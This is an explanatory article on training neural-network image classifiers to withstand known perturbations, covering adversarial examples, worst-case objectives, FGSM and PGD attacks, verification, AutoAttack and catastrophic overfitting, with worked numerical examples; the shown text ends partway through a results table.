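# Training neural networks to withstand known perturbations

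## What does it mean to train with knowledge of a perturbation?

Robust training is a family of methods for training neural networks to keep their outputs correct under certain perturbations, which are changes to an input that should not change the correct output. The designer describes these perturbations in advance and uses the description during training. A photograph of a stop sign still shows a stop sign after a slight shift in brightness, a tilt of the camera or a fall of snow, but a network that classifies the original correctly may misclassify any of the altered versions. Most of the research concerns image classifiers.

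### Classifiers, loss and ordinary training

A classifier assigns each input to one of a fixed list of classes. An image classifier receives an image as a list of pixel values, usually on a scale from 0 (black) to 1 (full brightness). It computes one score per class and predicts the class with the highest score (Brau, Piras and colleagues, *Lipschitz Thinking*, 2026). A standard formula, the softmax, turns the scores into probabilities. For example, if a network that distinguishes handwritten threes from sevens gives an image a score of 3 for "three" and 1 for "seven", the softmax converts these to probabilities of about 0.88 and 0.12.

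The loss measures how badly the scores fit the true label of one example. For classification, the usual choice is cross-entropy, the negative natural logarithm of the probability that the network assigns to the correct class. For the image above, the loss is about 0.13 if the true label is three and about 2.13 if it is seven.

Ordinary training looks for the weights, the adjustable numbers inside the network, that minimize the average loss over a set of labelled examples. The training program repeatedly calculates the gradient, which is how the loss would respond to a small change in each weight, and moves every weight a little in the direction that lowers the loss. Because the average includes only the training examples, a network can reach a very low average loss and still have a high loss on images that differ only slightly from them.

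### The discovery of adversarial examples

An adversarial example is a perturbed input chosen to make the model err. NIST (2025), the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, traces the idea to Kearns and Li in 1988 and to two later papers on spam filters, by Dalvi and colleagues in 2004 and Lowd and Meek in 2005. Those filters were linear classifiers, which multiply each feature of an email, such as the count of a given word, by a fixed weight and add up the results. Spammers could evade them by disguising suspicious words or inserting words typical of legitimate mail. According to *Wild Patterns* (2017), a history of the field, the view then spread that nonlinear classifiers might resist such manipulation better.

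Two groups independently undermined that hope in 2013. Biggio, Corona and colleagues (2017) treated the attack as an optimisation problem in *Evasion attacks against machine learning at test time*, which was published in 2013 and posted openly four years later. They attacked a classifier that computes a single score and flags a sample as malicious when the score is positive. The attack starts from a malicious sample and repeatedly changes its features in the direction that lowers the score fastest, while staying within a fixed distance of the starting point.

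Biggio and colleagues tried the attack on PDF files, represented by counts of about 100 structural keywords. The attacker could only add keywords, since removing content tends to corrupt the file. Five to ten additions were nearly always enough to get malware past a linear support vector machine, a widely used classifier at the time. Neural networks seemed to hold out much better, but this was because their score was almost flat far from the boundary between the classes, so the attack had no slope to follow. When the researchers added a term that drew the attack towards regions full of legitimate files, it got past the networks more often.

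In *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) found the same fragility in deep image classifiers and coined the term "adversarial example". In one demonstration, they made nearly invisible changes to varied photographs, and a well-known network then labelled them all ostriches. Testing with random noise would have missed the problem almost entirely, as their experiment on handwritten digits showed. Random noise strong enough to make the digits hard to read left 51% of them correctly classified, while far smaller changes computed to cause errors left none.

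Many of the altered images also fooled networks with a different architecture or different training data. *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (2014) points out that linear classifiers share the weakness, so depth is not the whole explanation. Szegedy and colleagues partly explained the weakness by noting that each layer of a network can magnify a change in its input. The upper limits they calculated for each layer's magnification were large.

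### Perturbation sets and the measurement of size

To train a network against perturbations, a designer has to specify the perturbation set, which contains all the changes the designer assumes are possible for a given input. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, call this set S. For images, they choose it so that every altered image still looks like the original to a person.

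The simplest such set contains every change up to a maximum size, usually written ε (epsilon). In their survey *Adversarial Training*, Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2024) also require the altered pixel values to stay between 0 and 1, so that the result is still an image. Size is commonly measured as either the largest change to any single pixel value (the ℓ∞ norm) or the Euclidean length of the whole change (the ℓ2 norm), which is the square root of the sum of the squared changes to each pixel value.

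Suppose an image has four pixels. One perturbation shifts all four by 0.03, and another shifts only one, by 0.06. Their sizes are 0.03 and 0.06 by the largest-change measure, but both have a Euclidean length of 0.06, because √(4 × 0.03²) = 0.06. If ε is 0.04 and size is measured by the largest change, the perturbation set includes the first perturbation but not the second.

On real images, the two measures can rank the same two perturbations in opposite orders of size. CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small colour photographs in ten classes, has images of 32 by 32 pixels with three colour values each, or 3,072 numbers. *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (Robey, 2024) uses a common limit for these images, ε = 8/255 in the largest-change measure, which is eight steps on the 256-level scale of an ordinary image file. A perturbation that moves all 3,072 values by that much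 has a Euclidean length of about 1.74. Switching one value from 0 to 1 has a Euclidean length of only 1, although its largest change is about 32 times the limit. Readers therefore need to know the measure to interpret a value of ε.

The limit also depends on the data. For MNIST, a collection of grey-scale handwritten digits, Robey uses a limit of 0.3, nearly ten times as large. Digits are mostly black and white, so a person can still read them after a change that would spoil a photograph.

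### Four forms of prior knowledge

A designer can set a size limit without knowing what causes the change, but such a limit describes many ordinary changes poorly. For example, an image might show a white vertical line, one pixel wide, on a black background. If the line moves one pixel to the right, the affected values change from 1 to 0 or from 0 to 1, the largest change possible, though a person would hardly notice it. Any size limit loose enough to allow that shift would also allow changes that erase the line.

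For changes like this, the designer can specify the transformation instead. In *Exploring the Landscape of Spatial Robustness*, Engstrom, Tran and colleagues (2017) allowed rotations of up to 30 degrees combined with shifts of up to about a tenth of the image's width or height. Because only three numbers (an angle, a horizontal shift and a vertical shift) describe each transformation, they could test a grid of 31 angles and five shifts in each direction, or 775 combinations per image. They counted an image as a failure if the network misclassified it under any combination. For networks with standard training, accuracy fell from 99% to 26% on MNIST, from 93% to 3% on CIFAR-10 and from 76% to 31% on ImageNet, a much larger collection of photographs.

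Snow and haze have no such short formula, but the designer can train a second network, a generator, to turn a clear image into a snowy or hazy one, with settings that vary the effect. The perturbation set is everything the generator can produce from a given image. Robey calls these generators "models of natural variation". How well the approach works depends on how closely the generated weather resembles real weather.

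Knowledge can also take the form of a logical rule relating inputs to outputs. Flinkow, Casadio and colleagues (2025), in *A General Framework for Property-Driven Machine Learning*, write such rules as "for every input x, if P(x) then Q(f(x))", where f is the network, P is a condition on the input and Q is a condition on the output. Their standard example is ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. One of its rules is that the network must not advise "clear of conflict" when an intruding aircraft is dangerously close. The rule does not specify which way to turn or how sharply. It applies to every combination of sensor readings in the stated range, whether or not a training example lies nearby.

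Rules can also rank mistakes. Flinkow and colleagues cite a rule for a collection of photographs in a hundred classes. It concerns the total probability that the network gives to the classes for people, so that the network learns to be more likely to mistake a man for a boy than for a bicycle. Robustness to perturbations within a size limit fits the same template. P requires the altered image to lie within ε of a given training image, and Q requires the outputs for the two images to be nearly the same.

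Choosing among these forms is a judgement about the conditions in which the network will be used, and it cannot be settled mathematically. In their tutorial slides *Adversarial Robustness*, Mądry and Kolter list size limits, rotations and shifts among the candidates and call the choice "an important question (that we put aside)". Much of the literature has also put it aside and studied size limits.

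### The worst-case training objective

Once the perturbation set is fixed, the goal of training changes from a low average loss to a low average worst-case loss. Mądry and colleagues write it as

$$\min_{\theta}\; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim D}\Big[\max_{\delta\in S} L(\theta,\, x+\delta,\, y)\Big]$$

In this expression, L is the loss of a network with weights θ on the input x after a perturbation δ, when the correct label is y. The maximum is the largest loss that any perturbation in S can cause on that example. 𝔼 is the average of these worst-case losses over examples drawn from the data D, and the minimum over θ is the smallest average that any choice of weights can achieve. If S contains only the perturbation "no change", this is ordinary training.

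An invented case with two images and two possible settings of the weights shows how the goals can part ways.

| Weights | Image A: original loss | Image A: worst loss | Image B: original loss | Image B: worst loss | Average original loss | Average worst loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Setting 1 | 0.1 | 2.3 | 0.5 | 0.7 | 0.30 | 1.50 |
| Setting 2 | 0.3 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.8 | 0.45 | 0.70 |

Ordinary training selects setting 1 because it has the lower average loss on the original images. Training on the worst-case objective selects setting 2 because, although its loss on the originals is somewhat higher, no allowed change to image A raises the loss greatly.

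The attacker solves the maximization by finding the worst perturbation for fixed weights, and the defender solves the minimization by finding weights that keep the loss low under those perturbations. Mądry and Kolter stress that both can use the gradient of the loss. The gradient with respect to the weights shows how to lower the loss by retraining, and the gradient with respect to the pixels shows how to raise it by altering the image. In their example, adding a computed pattern, scaled down to 0.005 of its strength, changes the network's classification from "pig" with 91% confidence to "airliner" with 99% confidence.

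The other forms of knowledge need only small changes to the formula. For a rotation, the maximum is taken over angles and shifts, and the transformed image replaces x + δ. For a generator, the maximum is taken over the generator's settings. For a logical rule, the loss inside the maximum measures how far the output is from satisfying the rule. *A Foundation for Differentiable Logics using Dependent Type Theory* (2026) describes searching the inputs that meet the rule's condition for the worst violation, then adjusting the weights to reduce it.

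If the worst-case loss on an example is small enough, no perturbation in S can make the network misclassify that example. This guarantee makes the objective appealing, but it does not cover perturbations outside S. For neural networks of useful size, the exact maximum loss is usually infeasible to compute, and a search that misses the worst perturbation underestimates it. Many of the differences among training methods come from how they handle this problem.

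### Where the knowledge enters

A designer can use a known perturbation set in training in four ways. The first is to alter the training examples, either at random or by searching for the worst allowed change, while keeping the original labels. The second is to add a penalty to the loss that grows with the network's sensitivity to the perturbations or with its violations of a rule. The third is to build the network from layers that provably never magnify a change by more than a known factor. The fourth is to calculate a proven upper bound on the loss over the whole perturbation set and train the network to make that bound small.

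Methods for logical rules span the same range. *Quantitative Linear Logic for Neuro-Symbolic Learning and Verification* (2026) describes a range from methods that write the rule into the training objective to methods that build it into a dedicated layer, so that every output satisfies the rule by design. All of these methods apply before the network's weights are fixed, whereas testing and verification examine the network afterwards.

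## How does robust training differ from testing and verification?

Robust training changes a network, while testing and verification only evaluate it. Kohli, Dvijotham and colleagues drew this distinction for the AI laboratory DeepMind in *Identifying and eliminating bugs in learned predictive models* (2019). They defined a bug as any behaviour that departs from a network's specification, such as a label that changes after a tiny change to the image. Adversarial testing searches for inputs that break the specification, robust learning trains the network to meet it, and formal verification proves that the network meets it for every input in a given set.

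In one example, software agents learned to find a goal in 3D mazes. The agents matched human performance on average, and tests on randomly chosen mazes almost never revealed a problem. A deliberate search for failures found surprisingly simple mazes in which the agents never reached the goal. The researchers then knew what to fix, but the agents would keep failing in those mazes until someone retrained them.

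Huang, Kroening and colleagues (2018) note in *A Survey of Safety and Trustworthiness of Deep Neural Networks* that testing needs less computation than verification and so works on the largest networks, but provides no provable guarantee.

### Bounding the true figure from two sides

A test that finds 300 failures shows that there are at least 300. Goodfellow and Papernot point out in *The challenge of verification and testing of machine learning* that security requires an upper limit on the number of failures. They quote the computer scientist Edsger Dijkstra, who said that testing "shows the presence, not the absence of bugs".

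The figure that matters is robust accuracy, the share of test inputs that a network classifies correctly under every perturbation in the set. Researchers can rarely compute it exactly, so they measure two other quantities. Attacked accuracy is the share of inputs that the network still classifies correctly under a particular attack. Certified accuracy is the share for which a verifier has proved that the network is correct over the whole perturbation set. For the same test inputs and the same perturbation set,

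$$\text{certified accuracy} \;\le\; \text{robust accuracy} \;\le\; \text{attacked accuracy}$$

The first inequality holds because a proof rules out every failure, so each certified input is robust. The second holds because an attack can miss a perturbation that causes a failure, so some inputs that withstand the attack may not be robust.

Suppose a network correctly classifies 900 of 1,000 unaltered test images. An attack finds adversarial examples for 300 of the 900, and a verifier proves 450 of the remaining 600 safe. Attacked accuracy is 60%, certified accuracy is 45%, and robust accuracy lies between them. Its exact value is uncertain because the attack found no adversarial examples for the other 150 images, but the verifier could not prove them safe. A stronger attack might lower attacked accuracy and a better verifier might raise certified accuracy, but neither would make the network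 more robust.

The gap between attacked and certified accuracy can be narrow. Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, measured an attacked accuracy of 93.96% for an MNIST classifier whose designers had proved a certified accuracy of 93.32%. Tjeng, Xiao and Tedrake (2017), in *Evaluating Robustness of Neural Networks with Mixed Integer Programming*, closed the gap for another MNIST classifier at ε = 0.1. They found an adversarial example for 4.38% of the test images and proved the other 95.62% safe, which gave the first exact robust accuracy for a classifier of this kind.

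Even an exact figure applies only to the chosen test images and perturbation set. Goodfellow and Papernot observe that nobody can list in advance all the natural inputs around which a classifier should be stable.

### A network small enough to check by hand

A network with two inputs shows what an exact answer involves. Its score is

$$s(x) = \text{relu}(x_1 + x_2) - \text{relu}(x_1 - x_2)$$

The function relu, short for rectified linear unit, replaces a negative number with zero and leaves other numbers unchanged. A positive score means the network has classified the input correctly. At the input (1, 0.5), the score is relu(1.5) − relu(0.5) = 1.0. In the perturbation set, each coordinate can move by up to 0.3 in either direction, so x₁ ranges from 0.7 to 1.3 and x₂ from 0.2 to 0.8.

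The sum x₁ + x₂ is at least 0.9 everywhere in this range, so the first relu always returns its input unchanged. The second depends on which coordinate is larger:

- If x₁ is at least x₂, the score is (x₁ + x₂) − (x₁ − x₂) = 2x₂. Since x₂ is at least 0.2, the score is at least 0.4.
- If x₁ is smaller than x₂, the second relu returns zero and the score is x₁ + x₂. Both coordinates are then at least 0.7, and x₂ is larger than x₁, so the score is above 1.4.

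The worst-case score is therefore exactly 0.4, which the network reaches at (1, 0.2), among other points. The score stays positive throughout, so the prediction at (1, 0.5) is robust.

Random noise gives more favorable results. If both coordinates move at random within their ranges, the average score is about 1.0, the same as with no noise. Of 1,000 random draws, only about 17 would score below 0.42.

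Enough random draws will come close to the worst case when there are two inputs, but not when there are thousands. For example, if a score is the sum of the 3,072 values in a CIFAR-10 image, an attacker who lowers every value by ε lowers the score by 3,072ε. Independent random shifts of up to ε mostly cancel out and typically move the score by about 32ε. This is one reason random noise did so little harm in the digit experiment of Szegedy and colleagues.

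An attack on the small network would search for the point (1, 0.2), and a verifier would try to prove that no point scores zero or less. A training method would instead adjust the weights, which here are all 1 or −1, to raise the 0.4.

### Complete and incomplete verifiers

The argument by cases is a complete verification of the small network at one input. *SoK* (Li, Xie and Li, 2020), a survey of certified robustness, describes verification as a search for the smallest margin in the perturbation set. The margin is the score of the correct class minus the highest score of any other class. If the smallest margin is positive, no perturbation in the set can make the network predict a wrong class.

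A complete verifier determines whether the smallest margin is positive, so when it fails to certify an input, an adversarial example exists. An incomplete verifier usually computes a provable lower bound on the margin, which may be much too low. If the smallest margin is 2 but the verifier can prove only that it is at least −1, the input is safe but the verifier cannot certify it. Kohli and colleagues call their method "sound but incomplete", meaning that it never certifies an input that has an adversarial example but fails to certify some safe inputs.

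Tjeng and colleagues note that a complete verifier with a time limit behaves like an incomplete one, because it leaves some questions open when time runs out. Extending the limit can settle more of those questions, whereas an incomplete verifier returns the same pessimistic bound however long its users wait.

Many incomplete verifiers replace each ReLU with looser linear constraints, which a computer can handle efficiently. In *A Convex Relaxation Barrier to Tight Robustness Verification of Neural Networks*, Salman, Yang and colleagues (2019) measured how much precision this loses by computing the best possible answer within a broad class of such methods, which took more than 22 years of processor time. Even that answer did little to close the gap between what verifiers could certify and what attacks could break, for either ordinary or robustly trained networks. This suggests that better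 engineering within that class will not help much.

### Why exact verification is hard

Each of the small network's two relus can be active (passing its input through) or inactive (returning zero), so there are at most four cases. A network with n relus can have up to 2ⁿ. Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017), in *Reluplex*, verified rules for prototype networks of the ACAS Xu collision-avoidance system. Each network had 300 relus, allowing about 10⁹⁰ combinations, but their program ignored most of the relus and tried both states only where it had to.

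No such shortcut is likely to work for every network, because the problem is NP-complete. Anyone can check a proposed solution quickly, but nobody knows a method that always finds one quickly. Katz and colleagues argued that the problem is NP-complete by translating another hard problem, 3-SAT, into a question about a network. A 3-SAT puzzle lists conditions on true-or-false variables. Each condition names three variables or their opposites and requires at least one of them to be true. The task is to decide whether some assignment of values satisfies all the conditions.

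To build the network, write true as 1 and false as 0. For a condition on q₁, q₂ and q₃, the network computes

$$1 - \text{relu}(1 - q_1 - q_2 - q_3)$$

which is 0 if all three are 0, and 1 otherwise. The output adds up these values over all the conditions. With 50 conditions, the output can reach 50 only if some assignment satisfies every one of them. A verifier that could always decide quickly whether the output can reach 50 would therefore solve 3-SAT quickly too.

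The original proof had gaps. Network inputs can take any value between 0 and 1, so the construction needs an extra part that rules out the values in between. *Reachability Is NP-Complete Even for the Simplest Neural Networks* (Sälzer and Lange, 2021) showed that the first version of this part failed to rule them out, and repaired it with the expression relu(½ − x) + relu(x − ½) − ½, which is zero only when x is 0 or 1. The paper also proved that the problem remains hard for networks with just one layer.

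In their proof, the difficulty comes from the on-off pattern of the relus. Once we fix which relus are active, the remaining problem is linear, and standard algorithms can solve it efficiently. Tjeng and colleagues could verify properties of some networks with more than 100,000 relus because many relus, like the first one in the small network, never switch within a small perturbation set. The verifier needs to consider both states only for the rest.

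Accepting an approximate answer does not entirely avoid the problem. Li and colleagues cite a result showing that, unless every NP-complete problem has a fast solution, no fast verifier can guarantee for every network that it will certify even a fixed fraction of the radius within which a prediction is safe.

### Robustness without proof, and proof without robustness

A network can be robust even if no one can prove it. Brau and colleagues give the example of a model trained on heavily altered images, which may be hard to fool but offers no way to show it. Li and colleagues report that most incomplete verifiers cannot certify high robustness for networks trained to resist attacks, although complete verifiers have done so for small ones. In those cases, the low certified accuracy understated the networks' robustness because the incomplete verifiers were weak.

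A model can also be easy to verify but not very robust. For example, the linear score x₁ − 2x₂ + 0.03 equals 0.03 at the input (1, 0.5). Moving each coordinate by up to d changes the score by at most 3d, so the prediction provably holds for every shift smaller than 0.01. But a shift of 0.02 in each coordinate can reverse the prediction.

Brau and colleagues add that a certificate for a single prediction shows only that the prediction is stable. If a network misclassifies a stop sign as a speed limit sign, a certificate guarantees that it will make the same mistake on every slightly altered version of the image. Certified accuracy avoids this problem by counting only certified inputs that the network classifies correctly.

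### Defences that passed weak tests

A network's accuracy under attack depends on the attack, so a weak attack makes any network look robust. In *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018) examined nine defences from ICLR 2018, a leading machine-learning conference. The defences had no proofs of robustness, but their designers had argued that they resisted attackers who knew the network's weights. Athalye and colleagues broke six completely and one partially, within the perturbation limits the designers had chosen.

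All seven suffered from gradient masking. Most attacks search for adversarial examples by following the gradient of the loss with respect to the input. A defence masks the gradient when it makes the gradient useless for this search without removing the adversarial examples. Biggio and colleagues encountered a version of this in 2013, when a nearly flat score gave their attack no slope to follow.

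Thermometer encoding, one of the broken defences, rewrites each pixel value as a row of ones and zeros, so that 0.66 becomes 1111110000. A slight change to the pixel usually leaves the row unchanged, so the gradient is zero almost everywhere. Athalye and colleagues ran the network as normal but calculated the gradient as if the encoding rose smoothly. Other defences altered each image at random before classifying it, so a gradient computed for one random alteration was a poor guide to the next. The designers of one such defence had dismissed an attack over many random choices as computationally "impossible", but Athalye and colleagues carried it out by averaging the gradient over a sample of those choices.

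| Defence | What it does | Accuracy under the designers' attack | Accuracy under the new attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thermometer encoding (CIFAR-10) | Turns pixel values into rows of ones and zeros | 50% | 0% |
| Input transformations (ImageNet) | Crop, compress or rebuild the image | Over 60% | 0% |
| Random resizing and padding (ImageNet) | Changes the image's size and position at random | 32.8% | 0% |
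| PixelDefend (CIFAR-10) | Moves the image towards more typical ones | 46% | 9% |

A weak attack is more harmful when designers also train against it. Adversarial training trains a network on perturbed inputs chosen to raise its loss. Combined with thermometer encoding, it seemed to reach 80% accuracy, but the new attack cut this to 30%, well below the roughly 50% that adversarial training achieved alone. Mądry and colleagues' plain adversarial training was one of the two defences that showed no sign of masking.

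Athalye and colleagues also listed warning signs for testers. For example, a defence is suspect if random sampling finds adversarial examples that a gradient search misses, or if an attack with no size limit ever fails, since such an attack can replace the image with a different one. Other researchers began to treat the absence of these signs as proof that a defence was sound. Popovic, Paudel and colleagues (2022) studied defences that inject random noise into the network. In *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security*, they warned against relying on the list this way because it does not cover every form of masking.

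### AutoAttack as a standard test

Croce and Hein found that even researchers who tried to follow published guidelines often tested their defences badly, because every attack needed tuning for each new defence. They built AutoAttack, a fixed set of four attacks with no settings to adjust. Two follow the gradients of different loss functions, a third looks for the smallest change that alters the prediction, and the fourth, Square Attack, searches at random without using gradients. A defence fails on an image if any of the four attacks succeeds.

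The variety matters because a trivial change to a network can disable one kind of attack. If a network gives the correct class a score of 3 and the other class a score of 1, multiplying both scores by 100 changes no prediction, but it brings the probability of the correct class so close to 1 that a computer rounds it to 1. The gradient of the cross-entropy loss is then zero, so an attack that follows this gradient has no direction in which to change the image. Croce and Hein saw this in a CIFAR-10 network with a clean accuracy (its accuracy on unaltered images) of 81.30%. The attack based on cross-entropy reduced accuracy only to 79.67%, while Square Attack reduced it to 47.99% and the full set of attacks to 40.22%.

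Croce and Hein ran AutoAttack on 49 networks without random components, taken from recent papers on defences. For all but one network, accuracy under AutoAttack was lower than the original paper had reported. The drop exceeded 10 percentage points for 13 networks and 30 points for eight. For the exception, AutoAttack came within 0.03 points of an attack that required far more computation. Because the same procedure had worked on so many designs without adjustment, they proposed it as the minimum test for any new defence.

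Researchers largely adopted the proposal. *Reliable Robustness Evaluation via Automatically Constructed Attack Ensembles* (2022) describes RobustBench, a public leaderboard that uses AutoAttack to score more than 120 defences. In *Adversarial Frontiers*, Scionis, Melis and colleagues (2026) report that the ranking still relies on AutoAttack and criticise this on three grounds. AutoAttack does not show how far its result is from the true worst case, its fixed design prevents users from trading attack strength against computation, and the leaderboard compares networks at a single value of ε. When Scionis and colleagues varied ε for perturbations measured by Euclidean length, 17 CIFAR-10 defences moved at least five places. Their new sets of attacks matched or beat AutoAttack on most of the 13 defences they had set aside for the comparison.

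## How does training on worst-case examples work, and what does it cost?

Adversarial training implements the worst-case objective almost directly. For each training image, the training program searches for an allowed perturbation that raises the loss, then adjusts the weights to lower the loss on the perturbed image. The search has to be strong enough to find real weaknesses but fast enough to run millions of times.

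### The one-step attack

The cheapest search in common use is the fast gradient sign method (FGSM), which Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy introduced in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*. It replaces an input x, whose correct label is y, with

$$x + \varepsilon \cdot \text{sign}\big(\nabla_x L(\theta, x, y)\big)$$

The gradient ∇ₓL gives the rate at which the loss rises as each pixel value increases. The sign function keeps only the direction (+1, −1 or 0), so each pixel value moves by the full ε in whichever direction raises the loss.

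For a linear score, using only the sign of the gradient gives the most damaging perturbation allowed. It moves every value by the full ε, including those with small weights, which lowers the score by ε times the sum of the weights' absolute values. Goodfellow and his coauthors tried this with ε = 0.25 on a linear classifier that told handwritten threes from sevens, and its error rate rose from 1.6% to 99%.

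A neural network's loss is often close to linear near a given input, even though the network itself is not linear. In the small two-input network, the score near the input (1, 0.5) is 2x₂, so a small change to x₁ has no effect. With ε = 0.3, FGSM therefore leaves x₁ at 1 and lowers x₂ from 0.5 to 0.2, which reduces the score from 1.0 to 0.4, the exact worst case found earlier.

### Projected gradient descent

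Where the loss curves, one large step can overshoot or head in a direction that stops being useful halfway. Projected gradient descent (PGD) takes several smaller steps and recomputes the gradient after each:

$$x^{t+1} = \Pi\Big(x^t + \alpha \cdot \text{sign}\big(\nabla_x L(\theta, x^t, y)\big)\Big)$$

Here α is the step size and Π is the projection, which moves any point outside the perturbation set to the nearest point inside it. If the set allows each pixel value to change by at most ε, projection clips larger changes to a size of ε.

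The loss is the cross-entropy, which for a single score s is ln(1 + e⁻ˢ). On the small network, three steps of 0.1 give the following path.

| Step | Input | Score | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | (1, 0.5) | 1.0 | 0.31 |
| 1 | (1, 0.4) | 0.8 | 0.37 |
| 2 | (1, 0.3) | 0.6 | 0.44 |
| 3 | (1, 0.2) | 0.4 | 0.51 |

A fourth step would take x₂ to 0.1, outside the permitted range, and the projection would return it to 0.2. PGD does no better than FGSM in this example, but it usually does better on a real network. Attackers often strengthen it by restarting from several random points in the perturbation set and keeping the worst result.

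### The training loop

Wong, Rice and Kolter (2020), in *Fast is better than free*, set out adversarial training with PGD as a short program. For each labelled image x in the training set, the program does the following:

1. Set the perturbation δ to zero, or to random values between −ε and ε.
2. Compute the gradient of the loss at x + δ with respect to δ, and add α times its sign to δ.
3. Clip every entry of δ to the range from −ε to ε.
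4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the attack has taken N steps.
5. Compute the gradient of the loss at x + δ with respect to the weights, using the original label, and update the weights to lower that loss.

The program then moves to the next image, and it goes through the whole training set many times. It has to attack each image again on every pass because the weights have changed since the previous pass.

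One update on the small network shows why. Suppose only the two output weights can change, so the score is a·relu(x₁ + x₂) − b·relu(x₁ − x₂), with a and b both starting at 1. At the attacked input (1, 0.2), the relus return 1.2 and 0.8. A gradient step with a learning rate of 0.1 raises a to about 1.05 and lowers b to about 0.97, which raises the score at (1, 0.2) from 0.40 to 0.48. But the lowest score in the perturbation set is now 0.46, at (0.7, 0.2). The worst-case score has therefore risen by less than the score at the attacked point, and the search for the worst point has to start again.

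Mądry and colleagues justify step 5 with Danskin's theorem. It implies that if the search finds the true maximum of a smooth loss, the gradient at that point gives a direction that lowers the worst-case loss. Neither condition quite holds, because ReLUs have kinks and the search is approximate, but in their experiments the loss on attacked training images still fell steadily.

For CIFAR-10, they trained with seven steps of 2/255 and a limit of 8/255. The network reached 87.3% accuracy on clean images and 45.8% under a 20-step attack. With ordinary training, the same design reached 95.2% on clean images. Ordinary networks have almost no resistance at this limit. In *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment*, Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli (2026) tested one that had 94.78% accuracy on clean images and 0% under attack.

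Robust training also needs larger networks. When Mądry and colleagues trained very small networks against PGD, some ended up predicting the same class for every image, although the same networks had good accuracy after ordinary training. The decision boundary has to be more complicated in robust training because it must keep a whole box around each image on the correct side, not just the image.

Wong and colleagues explain that generating worst-case examples with an N-step attack makes training roughly N times slower, because each step needs its own gradient. They put the time for Mądry and colleagues' CIFAR-10 training at about 80 hours.

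### Why a low training loss proves nothing

Because the search can miss the worst perturbation, training minimises only a lower bound on the worst-case loss, as Brau and colleagues point out. The true worst-case loss may not fall when this bound does.

PGD can miss the worst case in the small network. At the input (0.1, 0.2), the score is 0.3, and each coordinate can again move by up to 0.3. PGD with steps of 0.1 lowers both coordinates together and arrives at (−0.1, 0). Both relus return zero there, so the gradient vanishes and the search stops with a score of 0 and a loss of 0.69. If the search starts from (0.3, 0.1) instead, it moves to (0.3, −0.1), where the score is −0.2 and the loss is 0.80. This is the true worst case, and a program that used only the first start would never train on it.

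Mądry and colleagues checked whether PGD was missing perturbations with much higher loss on real networks. They restarted it from 100,000 random points around each of several test images and found that the final losses clustered tightly, with no outliers. They conjectured that no gradient-based attack would do much better, but acknowledged that isolated points with a much higher loss might exist.

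In their own results, accuracy under attack fell as the attack used more computation. The CIFAR-10 network's accuracy was 56.1% under FGSM, 50.0% under seven steps of PGD and 45.8% under 20. On MNIST, lengthening the attack from 40 to 100 steps and restarting it 20 times lowered accuracy from 93.2% to 89.3%.

### Collapse under one-step training

Most of the computation in adversarial training goes to the repeated attack steps, so a simple way to reduce it is to train with FGSM alone, which takes only one step. Goodfellow and his coauthors did this in 2014 on MNIST, with a loss that gave equal weight to original and attacked images. The error rate on FGSM examples fell from 89.4% to 17.9%. Training on random noise of the same size barely helped, leaving error rates of 86% to 90%.

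Those tests used the same attack as the training. FGSM training can fail completely against a multi-step attack such as PGD. When this happens, accuracy under PGD drops to nearly zero partway through training, often within a single pass through the data, while accuracy under FGSM rises sharply, sometimes above clean accuracy. Wong and colleagues named this failure catastrophic overfitting and found that starting FGSM from a random point in the perturbation set could prevent it. The following are their CIFAR-10 results at ε = 8/255, all obtained with the same techniques for speeding up training.

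| Training attack | Clean accuracy | Attacked accuracy (50-step PGD) | Training time (minutes) |
|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM from the original image | 85.18% | 0.00% | 12 |
| FGSM from a random start | 85.32% | 44.01% | 12 |
| The same, step of 10/255 | 83.81% | 46.06% | 12 |
| The same, step of 16/255 | 86.05% | 0.00% | 12 |
| Seven-step PGD | 82.46% | 50.69% | 69 |

The collapse does not show in the two networks' clean accuracy. Jia, Zhang and colleagues (2022) found in *Prior-Guided Adversarial Initialization for Fast Adversarial Training* that the random start only delayed the collapse, from about the 20th pass through the data to about the 70th.

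Researchers disagreed about why random starts helped. Wong and colleagues suspected that they gave the network a more varied set of attacks to learn from. Andriushchenko and Flammarion (2020), in *Understanding and Improving Fast Adversarial Training*, concluded that variety was not crucial. A random start followed by clipping produces a shorter perturbation on average, and FGSM's linear approximation is more accurate over a shorter distance. This explains why random starts stop working when ε is larger.

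In *Towards Understanding Fast Adversarial Training*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2020) proposed instead that the random start matters because it helps a network recover after a collapse. They tested this by removing the random start and running PGD for a few batches of images whenever a collapse began. The network collapsed and recovered several times but finished with good robustness, whereas training with a random start but without the PGD batches failed after about 15,000 batches.

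In *SORA*, Teymourian, Moslemi and colleagues (2026) took a collapsed network that had been trained with FGSM at 8/255 and attacked it with FGSM steps of other sizes. Accuracy was high for a step of 6/255 but fell sharply for a step of 2/255. Training had lowered the loss only around the distance at which FGSM always placed its examples, leaving a region of high loss between there and the original image. FGSM's full 8/255 step jumps over that region, but PGD's smaller steps land in it. The researchers call this "epsilon overfitting".

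SORA varies the step length. It compares the gradient before the FGSM step with the gradient after it, which training already computes to update the weights. If the two agree, the loss is close to linear and a long step is safe. If they disagree, the loss is curved and SORA shortens the step for the next batch. It then gives each pixel value a random step between zero and that length. In one run, a related measure of agreement began to fall about 50 batches before accuracy under FGSM and PGD visibly separated, early enough to act as a warning.

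The table below compares SORA with plain FGSM and two earlier remedies. N-FGSM adds stronger noise before the step and omits the clipping, while AAER penalises attacked images that have a lower loss than the originals. All four methods used the same small network, and attacked accuracy is accuracy under AutoAttack. PathMNIST contains medical images, and ImageNet-100 contains 100 classes from ImageNet.

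| Method | PathMNIST clean | PathMNIST attacked | ImageNet-100 clean | ImageNet-100 attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 36.54% | 0.42% | 15.98% | 0.00% |
| N-FGSM | 74.86% | 1.90% | 49.38% | 15.52% |
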